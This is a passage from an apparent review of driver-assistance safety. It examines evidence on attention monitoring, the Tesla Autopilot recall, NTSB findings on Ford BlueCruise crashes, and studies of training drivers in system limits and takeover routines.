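where *f* is the share of its expected crashes that fall in driving with the system on, *a* is the effect of the automation, including any attention it costs, and *m* is the effect of monitoring. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *f* is 10 percent, the automation raises crashes by 20 percent, and monitoring lowers them by 30. Total crashes then fall by 1 percent. If both the automation and the monitoring had no effect at all, the change would be zero, and a study would need an enormous amount of data to tell the two cases apart.

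The researchers didn't know *f*, because neither insurers nor police recorded whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The researchers also couldn't separate *a* from *m*, because they compared cars with and without Level 2, not cars with different kinds of monitoring. The cars were five to 11 years old, and newer systems may perform differently.

### Tesla's recall

Investigators start from crashes and work out what the driver was doing. The American regulator NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla struck something in its path in 211 of them, and 13 of these were fatal. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

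| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 s | 8 | 7% |

Most of these drivers had time to react. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Drivers had crashed even while meeting Autopilot's criteria for attention. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that could operate so widely.

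In 55 other crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the car crashed within five seconds. A better attention monitor might not have prevented these crashes, because a driver can watch the road and still believe that the car is steering.

The figures don't give a crash rate. Tesla mostly receives automatic data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. The sample also leaves out every driver who looked up when reminded and avoided a crash.

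In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, which Tesla made through software:

- a larger attention message, higher on the screen, in two models;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- stricter attention requirements near traffic controls off the motorway;
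- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- an optional setting that switches off the cruise control as well when the driver overrides the steering, so that the car slows noticeably.

By July 2025, 98.6 percent of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update, nine of them frontal, and the results of early tests. When the camera's view was obscured, NHTSA's test centre found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The setting meant to reduce mode confusion was off by default in cars already on the road.

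Twenty crashes don't prove the update failed, because the count was reported without the number of miles driven, and no reminder could prevent every crash. The 2024 documents raise but don't answer the question of whether the recall worked.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, is under separate investigation. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that typically precedes a recall. One concern is whether the system warns drivers adequately. NHTSA is also auditing Tesla's crash reporting because some reports arrived months late, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

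### A crash with the monitor on

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate cars, has examined what a camera-based driver monitor recorded before a fatal crash. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers two collisions in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving Ford's BlueCruise.

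On the night of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a motorway in San Antonio. BlueCruise was steering, and he was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane. The car in front of him swerved round it, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and the Honda's driver died.

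BlueCruise classified a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. The table combines BlueCruise's records with the distance left to the Honda, calculated at a constant speed.

| Time before impact | Distance left | Where the driver looked | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 970 m | Away for at least 5 s | Gave a visual and audible alert |
| 8 s | 267 m | Away for at least 5 s | Gave a second alert |
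| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 167 to 120 m | Screen | Rated him attentive |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 to 107 m | Road | Rated him attentive |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 to 53 m | Screen | Rated him attentive |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 to 40 m | Road | Rated him attentive |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 to 7 m | Screen | Rated him attentive |
| Last 0.2 s | 7 m | Road | Rated him attentive |

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, in glances too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard but long enough to restart the monitor's timer. The system's confidence that he was attentive ranged from medium to high. He later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", and he didn't remember any alerts.

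Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because false detections could cause needless braking. The emergency braking system didn't detect a hazard. So at that speed, avoiding the Honda depended on the driver staying attentive, which the monitor was supposed to ensure.

Euro NCAP's criterion for repeated glances would probably have caught his distraction. The criterion is 10 seconds of looking away in 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But a third alert might not have saved the Honda's driver, since the man had already gone back to the screen after each of the first two. The driver of the car in front estimated that she changed lanes between 5 and 15 seconds before the crash. If it was 5 seconds, her car may still have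 hidden the Honda when the second alert drew his eyes back to the road.

The Philadelphia crash a week later killed two people and exposed another weakness. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a limit of 45. The monitor recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. In a similar car, investigators found that the monitor couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight.

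The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require all new Level 2 cars to have monitors that count repeated short glances, recognise when a driver is looking at an object between her and the road, and time their alerts to minimise how long she looks away from the road. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars and to prevent drivers from using BlueCruise when emergency braking is switched off. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

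NTSB wants better monitoring, but it also favours designs that keep the driver involved, such as cooperative steering (Section 4). It cites a 2025 paper by Reagan and others in which drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving with a manufacturer's later Level 2 systems, which could steer for longer without a break, than with its earlier ones. Monitoring may therefore have to improve just to offset the effects of more capable automation. BlueCruise already had cooperative steering, but neither driver was steering before the crash.

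NHTSA is separately investigating BlueCruise. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that since 2021 Ford has notified regulators of 32 crashes, three of them fatal, in which it suspected its driving automation was on. Drivers have also sent regulators more than 2,000 reports of problems. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, adds that by Ford's account about three dozen of these reports involved crashes, nine of them in hands-free mode. Ford says BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and cites more than half a billion miles of use. But the San Antonio driver thought he was paying attention, and the monitoring system also classified him as attentive.

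### Connecting attention with crashes

The two field studies measured attention, the Subaru survey measured owners' opinions of a system meant to improve it, and the claims and police-report analyses measured crashes. Investigators have examined attention and crashes together, but only in cars that crashed. None of this work shows how many crashes a particular monitor prevents.

A randomised trial could test whether stricter driver monitoring reduces crashes. A manufacturer would send one version of the monitoring software to a random half of its cars and a stricter version to the rest. Random assignment would even out the differences in headlights and drivers that complicated Cicchino's comparison. The cars would record where drivers looked, every alert, and the miles driven with the system on and off. Researchers would then check whether the stricter version reduced crashes and long or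 repeated glances away from the road. They should count all crashes in each group, including those in unassisted driving, because a strict monitor might annoy drivers into switching the assistance off.

Such a trial would need a very large fleet. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of crashes required in the group with the ordinary monitor is roughly

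*n* = 7.85 × (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)²

where *r* is the crash rate with the stricter monitor divided by the rate with the ordinary one. If the stricter monitor prevents a fifth of crashes, *r* is 0.8 and *n* is about 353. The other group would have about 283. Ford's 32 reported crashes in half a billion miles work out at one per 16 million miles, so the trial would need some 11 billion miles of assisted driving. This estimate is crude, because Ford's two figures may not cover exactly the same driving and some crashes go unreported. Including minor collisions would reduce the distance, since they are much more common. At Ford's rate, the 14 drivers in the Autopilot study would have had less than a thousandth of a crash between them, which is why field studies of this size can measure only attention.

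Tesla's recall might offer a cheaper substitute for a trial. Cars received the update at different times, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the installation dates, the weekly mileage with and without the update, and the number of warnings. With complete crash records, researchers could compare updated cars with cars that did not yet have the update in the same week. This comparison would be weaker than a trial because owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers.

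The hardest part of linking alerts to crashes is getting complete crash records. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. In the San Antonio car, the module that should have stored BlueCruise's data recorded nothing about the crash. The NTSB wants new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of serious crashes and to record driver alerts and whether the system was available. In 2025, however, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider adding Level 2 data to the crash recorders in American cars. Since July 2024 the EU has required all new passenger cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, so the link may be easier to study in Europe.

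## Teaching drivers what the system cannot do

Driver monitoring can detect whether a driver is watching the road, but not whether she knows what her car can't handle. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the Ford's cruise control was not designed to slow for stationary vehicles (Section 5), and the driver could not have learned this by watching the road. Training is meant to teach drivers such limits in advance, so that they can decide when to switch the system on and when to drive without it.

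### How a wrong belief becomes a wrong decision

Drivers can notice a hazard but have a faulty mental model of how it will affect the car. For example, glare from a low sun can hide lane markings from the camera that a Level 2 system uses to find the lane. A driver on a motorway may notice the glare and still switch the system on, either because she can make out the lane and assumes that the car can too, or because she is half blinded and believes that the car's sensors can detect the lane better than she can. Participants gave both reasons in a University of Southampton simulator experiment, described in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023).

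The car may not correct a driver who overestimates the system. Merriman and colleagues point out that Level 2 systems can let drivers switch them on outside their operating conditions. A driver who underestimates a system, on the other hand, may leave it off when it would help her.

A second Southampton study, Merriman, Revell and Plant's *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?* (2023), divides the decision to switch on into three tasks. The driver scans the road, identifies anything that might be a hazard, and uses her knowledge of the system to judge whether it matters. As a rough model, her chance of correctly leaving the system off is

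chance of a right decision = *n* × *k*

where *n* is the chance that she notices the condition and *k* is the chance that, having noticed it, she knows the system can't cope. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training raises *k* from 60 to 90 percent. If she notices the condition 95 percent of the time, her right decisions rise from 57 to 86 percent. If she notices it only half the time, they rise from 30 to 45 percent. So the same lesson can be worth much less for a limit that is hard to see.

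### Manuals, videos, tutorials and displays

The owner's manual is the usual way to tell drivers about a system's limits, but many drivers don't read it. Merriman and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which 41 percent of 365 drivers had not read theirs, and the rest had read about half of it on average. They also cite research in which drivers who had read a manual still made wrong assumptions about the system, or the manual did not help them decide when to take over.

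A video can show what a system limit looks like. An interactive tutorial also requires the driver to respond, for example by answering a question about a road scene, and can correct her immediately. A 2019 study by Forster and colleagues compared an interactive tutorial with a manual. According to Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the manual and the tutorial both improved drivers' knowledge and performance, but the tutorial prepared them better for the change from Level 2 to Level 3.

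The car can also show information during the drive. In the Hyundai that Zhang and colleagues used, the lane icon blinked or turned from green to white when the system could not work reliably in a roadworks zone. With such a display, the driver doesn't have to remember a list of the system's limits. But she has to see the icon and know what the colours mean, and the display can't show a problem that the car hasn't detected. It also comes too late for her to plan ahead, for instance by deciding to drive a winding stretch manually.

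### Learning from video clips

Both Southampton studies used the same hypothetical system. Merriman and colleagues call it Level 4, but drivers had to do some monitoring in certain conditions and always decided whether to switch it on. It worked best at 50 to 70 mph on dry, fairly straight motorways with clear lane markings. Drivers had to do some monitoring on dual carriageways, in light rain or in moderately bright sun. They were supposed to leave the system off in heavy rain, fog or glare, in roadworks, on sharp bends, and where there were potholes, obstacles or faded markings.

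In the online study, Merriman and colleagues paired 96 drivers by age, how much control they felt they had over what happened to them on the road, and usually gender. Both drivers in each pair read a nine-page manual, and one also took an online course with 20 video clips of everyday driving. After each clip, these drivers rated how reliable the system would be, said whether it was safe to switch on, and explained why. They then got written feedback.

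Everyone judged 20 clips before the training and 20 different ones after it, this time without feedback. The table shows the average number of correct answers about whether to switch the system on.

| Training | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 11.1 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| Manual and clips | 9.8 | 17.8 | 8.0 |

The gains differed by 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect. However, 17 of the 20 clips in each test, and 17 of the 20 training clips, showed conditions in which the system should stay off. A driver who had learned only that the answer was usually "no" could have scored 17 without watching the clips, and the average score after the course was less than a point above that.

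Drivers' explanations are better evidence that they learned. Before training, 46 of the 48 drivers in each group would have switched the system on where the lane markings were poor. Afterwards, 39 of those who took the course named the markings as a reason to leave the system off, compared with 24 of those who had only the manual.

Trust in automation fell in both groups, by 7.5 points with the clips and 4.4 without, on a scale from 35 to 175. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A fall in trust is useful if it stops drivers from relying on the system where it fails, but harmful if they also stop using it where it works. Nobody drove in the study, so its results can't distinguish between these effects. The final test came only five minutes after the training.

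### Some training against none

The simulator experiment tested whether such knowledge affects decisions while driving. Merriman and colleagues added a memory aid, RUDPA (recognise, understand, decide, prepare and act), to the online course. The combined package took about 45 minutes. They randomly assigned 45 drivers to three groups of 15, which received the package, the manual or no training. The untrained drivers heard only a short description of what the system could do.

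Each driver went through five motorway scenarios. In each one, the driver drove manually for 30 seconds until the car signalled that the automation was available, then had two minutes to switch it on or decide to keep driving manually. Conditions were suitable for automation in two scenarios. The others had potholes and cracks, debris in the lane, or glare, which the researchers created by shining a torch at the screen from the roof of the car. The table shows how many of the 15 drivers in each group made the right decision.

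| Scenario | Right decision | No training | Manual | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, light traffic | On | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Suitable, busier traffic | On | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Potholes | Off | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Debris | Off | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Glare | Off | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| All decisions | | 43 of 75 | 55 of 75 | 57 of 75 |

Both trained groups made significantly more correct decisions than the untrained group. The effect, converted to a correlation, is about 0.56 for the manual and 0.64 for the package, and researchers usually call anything above 0.5 large. The drivers who took the package also switched the system on in suitable scenarios as often as the untrained drivers did. This suggests that they hadn't just learned to avoid using it, a possibility the online test could not rule out.

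But most of the improvement came from glare, which accounted for 11 of the 12 extra right decisions by the manual group and 10 of the 14 by the package group. On potholes and debris together, each trained group made 17 right decisions out of 30, while the untrained group made 13. The experiment shows that training can correct a widespread false belief about glare, but it is much weaker evidence that training helps with the system's limits in general. The researchers also didn't test the drivers' decisions before training, so some of the difference between groups may have existed from the start.

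The package did not lead to better decisions than the manual, but drivers who took it found the task less mentally demanding and gave fuller reasons for their choices. Merriman and colleagues take the fuller reasons as a sign of better mental models. They may also reflect practice, because these drivers had already explained 20 decisions during the course, in answer to the same question that the researchers asked in the simulator. Trust changed little, and the three groups didn't differ significantly.

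The manual probably worked better in this experiment than it would at home. It was nine pages long and covered only the automation, and its readers had 45 minutes to read it, although most finished in about 15. Of all participants, 68 percent said they had read their own car's manual, but most of these had read less than half of it. For many owners, the untrained group may therefore be a more realistic comparison than the group that read the manual.

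### Changing the content and the form

For the AAA Foundation study, Zhang and colleagues reproduced three real driver-assistance functions in a simulator at Pennsylvania State University. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead. Lane keeping assistance steers only when the car begins to drift out of its lane. The third function, a Level 2 system, combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring.

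In the first of two experiments, 60 drivers took a knowledge test and then watched a video about what each function did, how to switch it on and off, what its icons meant and where it might fail. A third of them received only this basic training. Another third also learned about drivers' own mistakes, such as overtrust and the belief that it was safe to use a phone. The researchers gave the remaining third the correct answers to the test and discussed their errors with them. The table shows how much scores rose after training, in percentage points.

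| Training | Adaptive cruise control | Lane keeping | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic video | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Video and drivers' mistakes | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Video and feedback | 29 | 12 | 16 |

Feedback produced the largest gains, but its advantage was statistically significant only for adaptive cruise control. The kind of training accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in gains. Even this result may overstate the benefit of feedback, because the tests before and after training contained the same questions. The feedback group had gone over the answers with a researcher, so these drivers could score higher by remembering them, without understanding the system any better.

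The drivers then completed nine short simulator drives, in which they were supposed to switch a function off when it reached a limit and otherwise leave it on. All three groups made the right decision about 70 percent of the time, with no significant difference between them. With 160 scored decisions per group, the margin of error when comparing two groups is at least 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Every participant had some training, so the results also do not show that training is useless for decisions.

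Learning about drivers' mistakes may also have helped drivers steer more steadily. When a function reached a limit, the position in the lane of drivers in that group varied with a standard deviation of 36 cm, compared with 45 cm in the feedback group and 42 cm in the basic video group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drivers who learned about mistakes had become more cautious. They cite a 2022 study by DeGuzman and Donmez, which used videos and did not test driving, in which training on the driver's responsibilities improved knowledge and intentions as much as training on limits did. The steering result is also uncertain, because nobody measured how steadily the groups drove before training. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

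The second experiment compared four forms of training in another 60 drivers, 15 in each group. Two groups trained by video, one with a plain demonstration and the other with questions and practice scenes added. The other two trained in the Hyundai on a test track, where one group watched a researcher use the functions and the other used them themselves. Training in the car improved knowledge slightly more than video did, mainly because drivers learned more about the Level 2 system from a demonstration in the car than from one on a screen. Trust after training was lowest among drivers who had practised in the car, but the researchers had not measured trust beforehand.

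Again, no form of training led to significantly better decisions. The track sessions included two limits, a roadworks zone and a sharp curve, while the videos covered a wider range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers trained in the car did better in situations like those on the track, and drivers trained by video did better in the others. Their published counts only loosely fit this pattern. In the three simulator scenarios with a curve or roadworks, drivers trained in the car made 72 percent of decisions correctly and those trained by video 66 percent. In the other six scenarios, the figures were 65 and 73 percent. Nearly all of the in-car group's advantage came from one scenario, a sharp curve with the Level 2 system on.

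Together with the Southampton results, this suggests that whether drivers are told about a system's limits matters more than how they are told. In both AAA experiments, drivers took the simulator test after the training, in the same session.

### Knowing a limit and recognising it

After training in the second AAA experiment, drivers answered about 90 percent of the questions on lane keeping assistance correctly, but they made only 60 percent of the decisions about it correctly in the simulator. Most of the gap came from one scenario, in which the vehicle ahead covered the lane line. Only 10 of the 60 drivers responded correctly, compared with 49 when the lines were faded and 49 in fog. Drivers can know that the system needs visible lane markings without realising that the vehicle ahead is hiding them.

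Although every driver had just been trained, the 540 simulator drives in this experiment included 28 collisions. Twelve of these happened on a sharp curve with adaptive cruise control on, which was one in five drives through that curve. Zhang and colleagues report that these drivers apparently failed to anticipate the curve, or didn't recognise that the car would not slow down for it.

Drivers in the Southampton pothole scenario explained their reasons after each decision, which makes it possible to roughly separate noticing a hazard from understanding it. The table shows how many drivers mentioned the damaged road and how many of those left the system off.

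| Group | Mentioned the road surface | Of these, left the system off |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9 of 15 | 2 |
| Manual | 6 of 15 | 5 |
| Package | 5 of 15 | 5 |

Among drivers who mentioned the damage, most of the untrained ones thought the car could cope with it, while nearly all the trained ones knew it could not. In the terms of the model above, training seems to have raised *k* but not *n*. But the numbers are very small, and a driver may notice a pothole without mentioning it. Merriman and colleagues say eye tracking would be needed to find out what the drivers had seen.

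In the debris scenario, most of the drivers who decided wrongly had noticed the first obstacle. They switched the system on after passing it and didn't expect more. Even if debris is on a list of the system's limits, drivers still have to judge how long to wait after seeing some. To judge whether the debris has ended, they need experience of roads as well as knowledge of the system.

Drivers may also recognise a limit and doubt that it matters. In the first AAA experiment, 43 percent of decisions were right in a dark tunnel and 48 percent on faded lane lines, compared with 98 percent in heavy traffic. The functions were programmed to keep working in all these conditions, and a few participants said they had left them on because they saw nothing go wrong. The researchers scored leaving them on as a mistake, but the drivers' reasoning was sensible given what they had seen.

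Scoring drivers against a strict list can also penalise good judgement. In Southampton, a few drivers left the system off in the suitable scenarios because of heavy traffic or another driver's erratic behaviour, neither of which was on the list. The researchers scored these decisions as wrong, but later argued that drivers should always be free to leave the system off when they consider the road unsafe, and that training should teach them to do so. Scoring drivers only on whether they agree with the manual would discourage the judgement that human agency depends on.

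### Forgetting and software updates

None of these three studies tested drivers again after days or months, so they can't show how long the knowledge lasts. Merriman and colleagues expect people to forget a manual sooner than an interactive course, citing a 2022 study that suggests people remember more after a month if they learned actively. If this applies to drivers, the package might work better than the manual over time, even though both led to equally good decisions on the day.

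Everyday driving may also weaken the lesson. Suppose a system fails in one tunnel out of 50. A driver who leaves it on has a 67 percent chance of passing through 20 tunnels without a failure (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If she does, she may well conclude that the warning about tunnels was wrong. A course could prepare her for this by explaining that a limit is a condition in which the system is less reliable, not one in which it always fails.

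The limits also differ between systems. Heavy traffic was a reason to switch off adaptive cruise control in the AAA study, but not the hypothetical system in the Southampton study. The AAA drivers struggled to tell apart even two functions in the same car. On a moderate motorway curve, the Level 2 system could slow to the posted limit, so the right decision was to leave it on, but only 58 percent did. Adaptive cruise control alone could not slow to the posted limit on a sharp rural bend.

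Software updates create the same problem within a single car. The update in Tesla's recall changed how Autopilot monitored attention in nearly all the recalled cars (Section 5), whether or not their owners had read about it. If an update removes a limit, a driver who learned the old limits may leave a useful function off. She may also discover that one warning is out of date and start to doubt the others. If an update adds a function or changes when an existing one works, she may rely on it in conditions she was never taught about.

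Merriman and colleagues would update the training by changing the video clips and keeping the method, for example if a system could now handle glare but had trouble with a particular road sign. This would help new students, but drivers who had already taken the course would also need to hear about the change. The car could show them a short clip and ask a question about it before they first used the updated function. None of the three studies tested such a reminder or measured what drivers knew before and after an update.

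Teaching drivers why a limit exists might make the knowledge last longer. The rule "the camera must be able to see the lane markings" covers snow, glare, worn paint and a vehicle across the line, and it remains true until the manufacturer changes how the system finds the lane. But drivers in the AAA study had learned that lane keeping depends on detecting the markings, and five out of six still failed to apply this when the vehicle ahead hid the line. They would probably need to practise on many different examples, including some where the hazard is easy to miss.

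## Practising the takeover

A driver who knows her car's limits can still take over badly. When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, she has to put down her phone, work out what is around her and start driving. Some courses teach this sequence as a routine, and others have drivers rehearse it.

### The CHAT routine

*Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020) sets out the takeover sequence as a checklist called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". It is a University of Nottingham study with the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. Shaw, Large and Burnett modelled CHAT on airline pilots' checklists and on "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", which British learner drivers memorise.

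- **Check.** The driver starts with herself. She puts her phone or tablet where it can't distract her, moves her seat back into position, makes sure she can reach the pedals and switches off any interior lights. Then she looks for hazards, in all the mirrors and in her blind spot.
- **Assess.** She judges how fast the vehicles around her are going and whether they are getting closer. She takes in the lanes, bends, weather and speed limit, and works out her next step, such as which lane she needs for her exit.
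- **Takeover.** Only now does she take control of the steering and pedals.

The routine puts the controls last, although many drivers reach for them first. *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Yao, 2021) describes a simulator experiment in which some drivers said they had instinctively put their hands on the wheel or a foot on the brake when the request came. Under the UN rules, taking hold of the wheel can complete the takeover if the car rates the driver as attentive (Section 3), so she could be driving before she has looked behind her.

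The Nottingham course was a 15-minute set of narrated slides that drivers worked through alone. The first half explained the automation levels and why people lose track of the traffic. The second half taught the routine, using a bird's-eye picture of a car surrounded by other vehicles. Drivers imagined being in the car when a takeover request came and picked out what they would need to check. The narrator then went through the vehicles ahead, behind and in the blind spot.

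In the simulator test, 11 drivers took this course and 13 spent the same time reading a manual adapted from Tesla's. Everyone practised a takeover on an empty road. The main drive included about ten minutes of Level 3 driving, during which most drivers read or used phones, tablets or laptops. The car then gave them about a minute's warning that they would have to resume driving, change lanes and leave at the next exit. As the warning began, another car came up close behind and stayed there.

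| | CHAT course | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the request and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| First look at the road or mirrors after the request | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Last look at the other task | 9.1 s | 32.5 s |
| Drivers who noticed the car behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few drivers. But the routine may not fully explain them. Five of the 11 CHAT drivers were not doing another task when the request came, compared with three of the 13 who had read the manual, so a larger share had nothing to put down. The course had also told drivers that they were responsible for the car throughout the journey and should keep track of their surroundings, which is stricter than most descriptions of Level 3. On average, the CHAT drivers checked a mirror every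 16 seconds while the car drove itself. Checking that often makes it hard to read a book, so the drivers took over better partly because they gave up some of the freedom that Level 3 offers.

The extra checks didn't lead to measurably better driving. In the ten seconds after the takeover, the groups didn't differ significantly in how steadily they kept their lane, and their steering corrections and distances from other cars were similar. Shaw and colleagues point out that the course taught no steering technique and that drivers met the surrounding traffic in different positions, which made their manoeuvres hard to compare. Both points are fair, but the experiment still gives no direct evidence that drivers who look more drive more safely.

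### What practice adds

CHAT drivers learned the routine from slides. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether practising a takeover at the wheel adds anything to learning about it. They split 48 drivers, all licensed for less than a year, into three groups of 16. The baseline group learned only how to operate the system. The second also had training in knowledge and attitude, which covered crashes, the limits of Level 3, how a demanding task affects takeovers, and drivers' legal duties in China. The third had all of this plus practice, a combination called KAP (knowledge, attitude, practice).

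Drivers practised the takeover in three steps. They first left their task and scanned the road, then took control with the pedal, wheel or a button, and then watched the traffic and chose whether to brake, change lanes or accelerate. They rehearsed this four times in the simulator, with feedback on their speed and accuracy after each attempt.

In the test, each driver faced four takeovers, caused by roadworks or dense fog, with 6 or 10 seconds' warning. Meanwhile, they did either sums at their own pace or a memory task paced by the computer. The table gives the differences from the baseline group.

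| | Knowledge and attitude | Knowledge, attitude and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take control | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter |
| Share of time looking at the task before the request | 15 points lower | 23 points lower |
| Average distance from the lane centre | No significant difference | 11 cm smaller |
| Workload, as drivers rated it from 0 to 20 | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower |
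| Trust in the automation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Because trust was similar in all three groups, Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains from KAP training may come more from procedural skill than from changed trust. Procedural skill could explain why workload ratings were lower with practice than in either other group, but it doesn't explain the faster takeovers, since drivers who had only knowledge and attitude training were just as fast. A stronger sense of responsibility explains the speed better. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which training on the driver's responsibilities produced faster takeovers than training on the system's limits.

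The evidence that practice improves steering is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. According to that conclusion, KAP drivers stayed closer to the lane centre than both other groups, but the reported difference is significant only against the baseline group. The KAP group also had more training and more time in the simulator, so familiarity with the equipment could explain some of its advantage.

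As in Nottingham, the trained drivers were less absorbed in their tasks before the request. KAP drivers completed fewer sums and looked at the mirrors and roadsides more. Their gaze covered a wider area than the other groups' while they did sums, but not during the memory task, which they couldn't pause. A video call might likewise prevent trained drivers from looking around as they have learned to.

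### One long session or three short ones

Yao investigated whether spreading practice over several days works better than doing it all in one day. In the training, at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, drivers were told to calm down, check the traffic carefully, and take over safely and smoothly. One group practised once a day for three days, another did all three sessions on the last of those days, and a control group had no training. All the drivers took the same simulator test before the training, after it and a week later, and played Tetris until each request to take over. The analysis covered 43 drivers.

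Neither one long training session nor three short ones made drivers respond faster. Averaged over all three tests, both trained groups turned the wheel less sharply than the control group and did not differ from each other. This average includes the test taken before training, so it is weak evidence for Yao's conclusion that training improved steering. If training had caused the difference, the trained groups should have improved more than the control group from one test to the next, but Yao found no significant evidence that they did.

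Drivers in all three groups, including the control group, kept their lane more steadily in the second test than in the first, and largely maintained this a week later. Yao attributes the improvement to the repetition of the same three scenes, which may have hidden any benefit of the training. Drivers may also learn something just from going through several takeovers, though perhaps only about those scenes.

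### Taking over before the car asks

At Level 2 the system may not issue a takeover request, so the driver has to anticipate danger and act on it. *Enhancing Novice Drivers’ Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles through Hazard Perception* (2024) tested whether training could help, using 32 new drivers in four groups of eight. One group watched videos about the limits of driver assistance. Another took a hazard-perception course designed for ordinary cars, which teaches drivers to predict danger from early signs. A third did both, and a baseline group learned only the basic operation of the system.

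Each driver then completed four simulated drives, each with a hazard that a careful driver could predict. The researchers counted how often drivers took over before the hazard developed. They also measured the smallest time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's speed. At 30 m/s, a distance of 45 metres is a gap of 1.5 seconds.

Drivers who had both kinds of training took over early more often than the baseline group and kept larger gaps. Training on limits alone increased the gap only for simple hazards with a single warning sign, and didn't lead to significantly more early takeovers. Hazard-perception training alone led to fewer early takeovers than in the baseline group.

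The advantage of combining the two fits the model in Section 6, since hazard training should help a driver notice a condition and training on limits should help her judge whether the system can cope with it. But the model doesn't explain why hazard training alone did worse than almost no training. Perhaps those drivers recognised the danger but trusted the car to handle it, or perhaps the groups of eight differed from the start. Either way, a good course for ordinary driving may not also help in an assisted car.

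### When a faster takeover is a worse one

These studies assess takeovers by how quickly drivers respond, where they look and how smoothly they drive. A poor takeover can score well on any of these measures.

| Measure | Counts as better | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Shorter | The driver takes control before she has looked around |
| Mirror checks | More | She looks at a mirror without noticing what is in it |
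| Steering and lane position | Smoother and steadier | She stays neatly in a lane that she ought to leave |
| Speed | Steadier | A careful driver who slows down gets a worse score |

The middle two problems can occur together. At least one of the four occurred in Nottingham, where a driver who had read the manual looked in the mirror but missed the car behind. In the Tsukuba training study, drivers' speed varied more in the later tests, whether or not they had been trained. Yao suggests that they had become more defensive and were slowing down repeatedly to stay safe.

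Another of Yao's experiments compared a sudden system failure, in which the automation stopped as soon as it issued the request, with a request after which it kept running for a while. Drivers responded faster to the failure, more because of pressure than skill, but steered less well, which fits the earlier finding on shorter warnings (Section 3).

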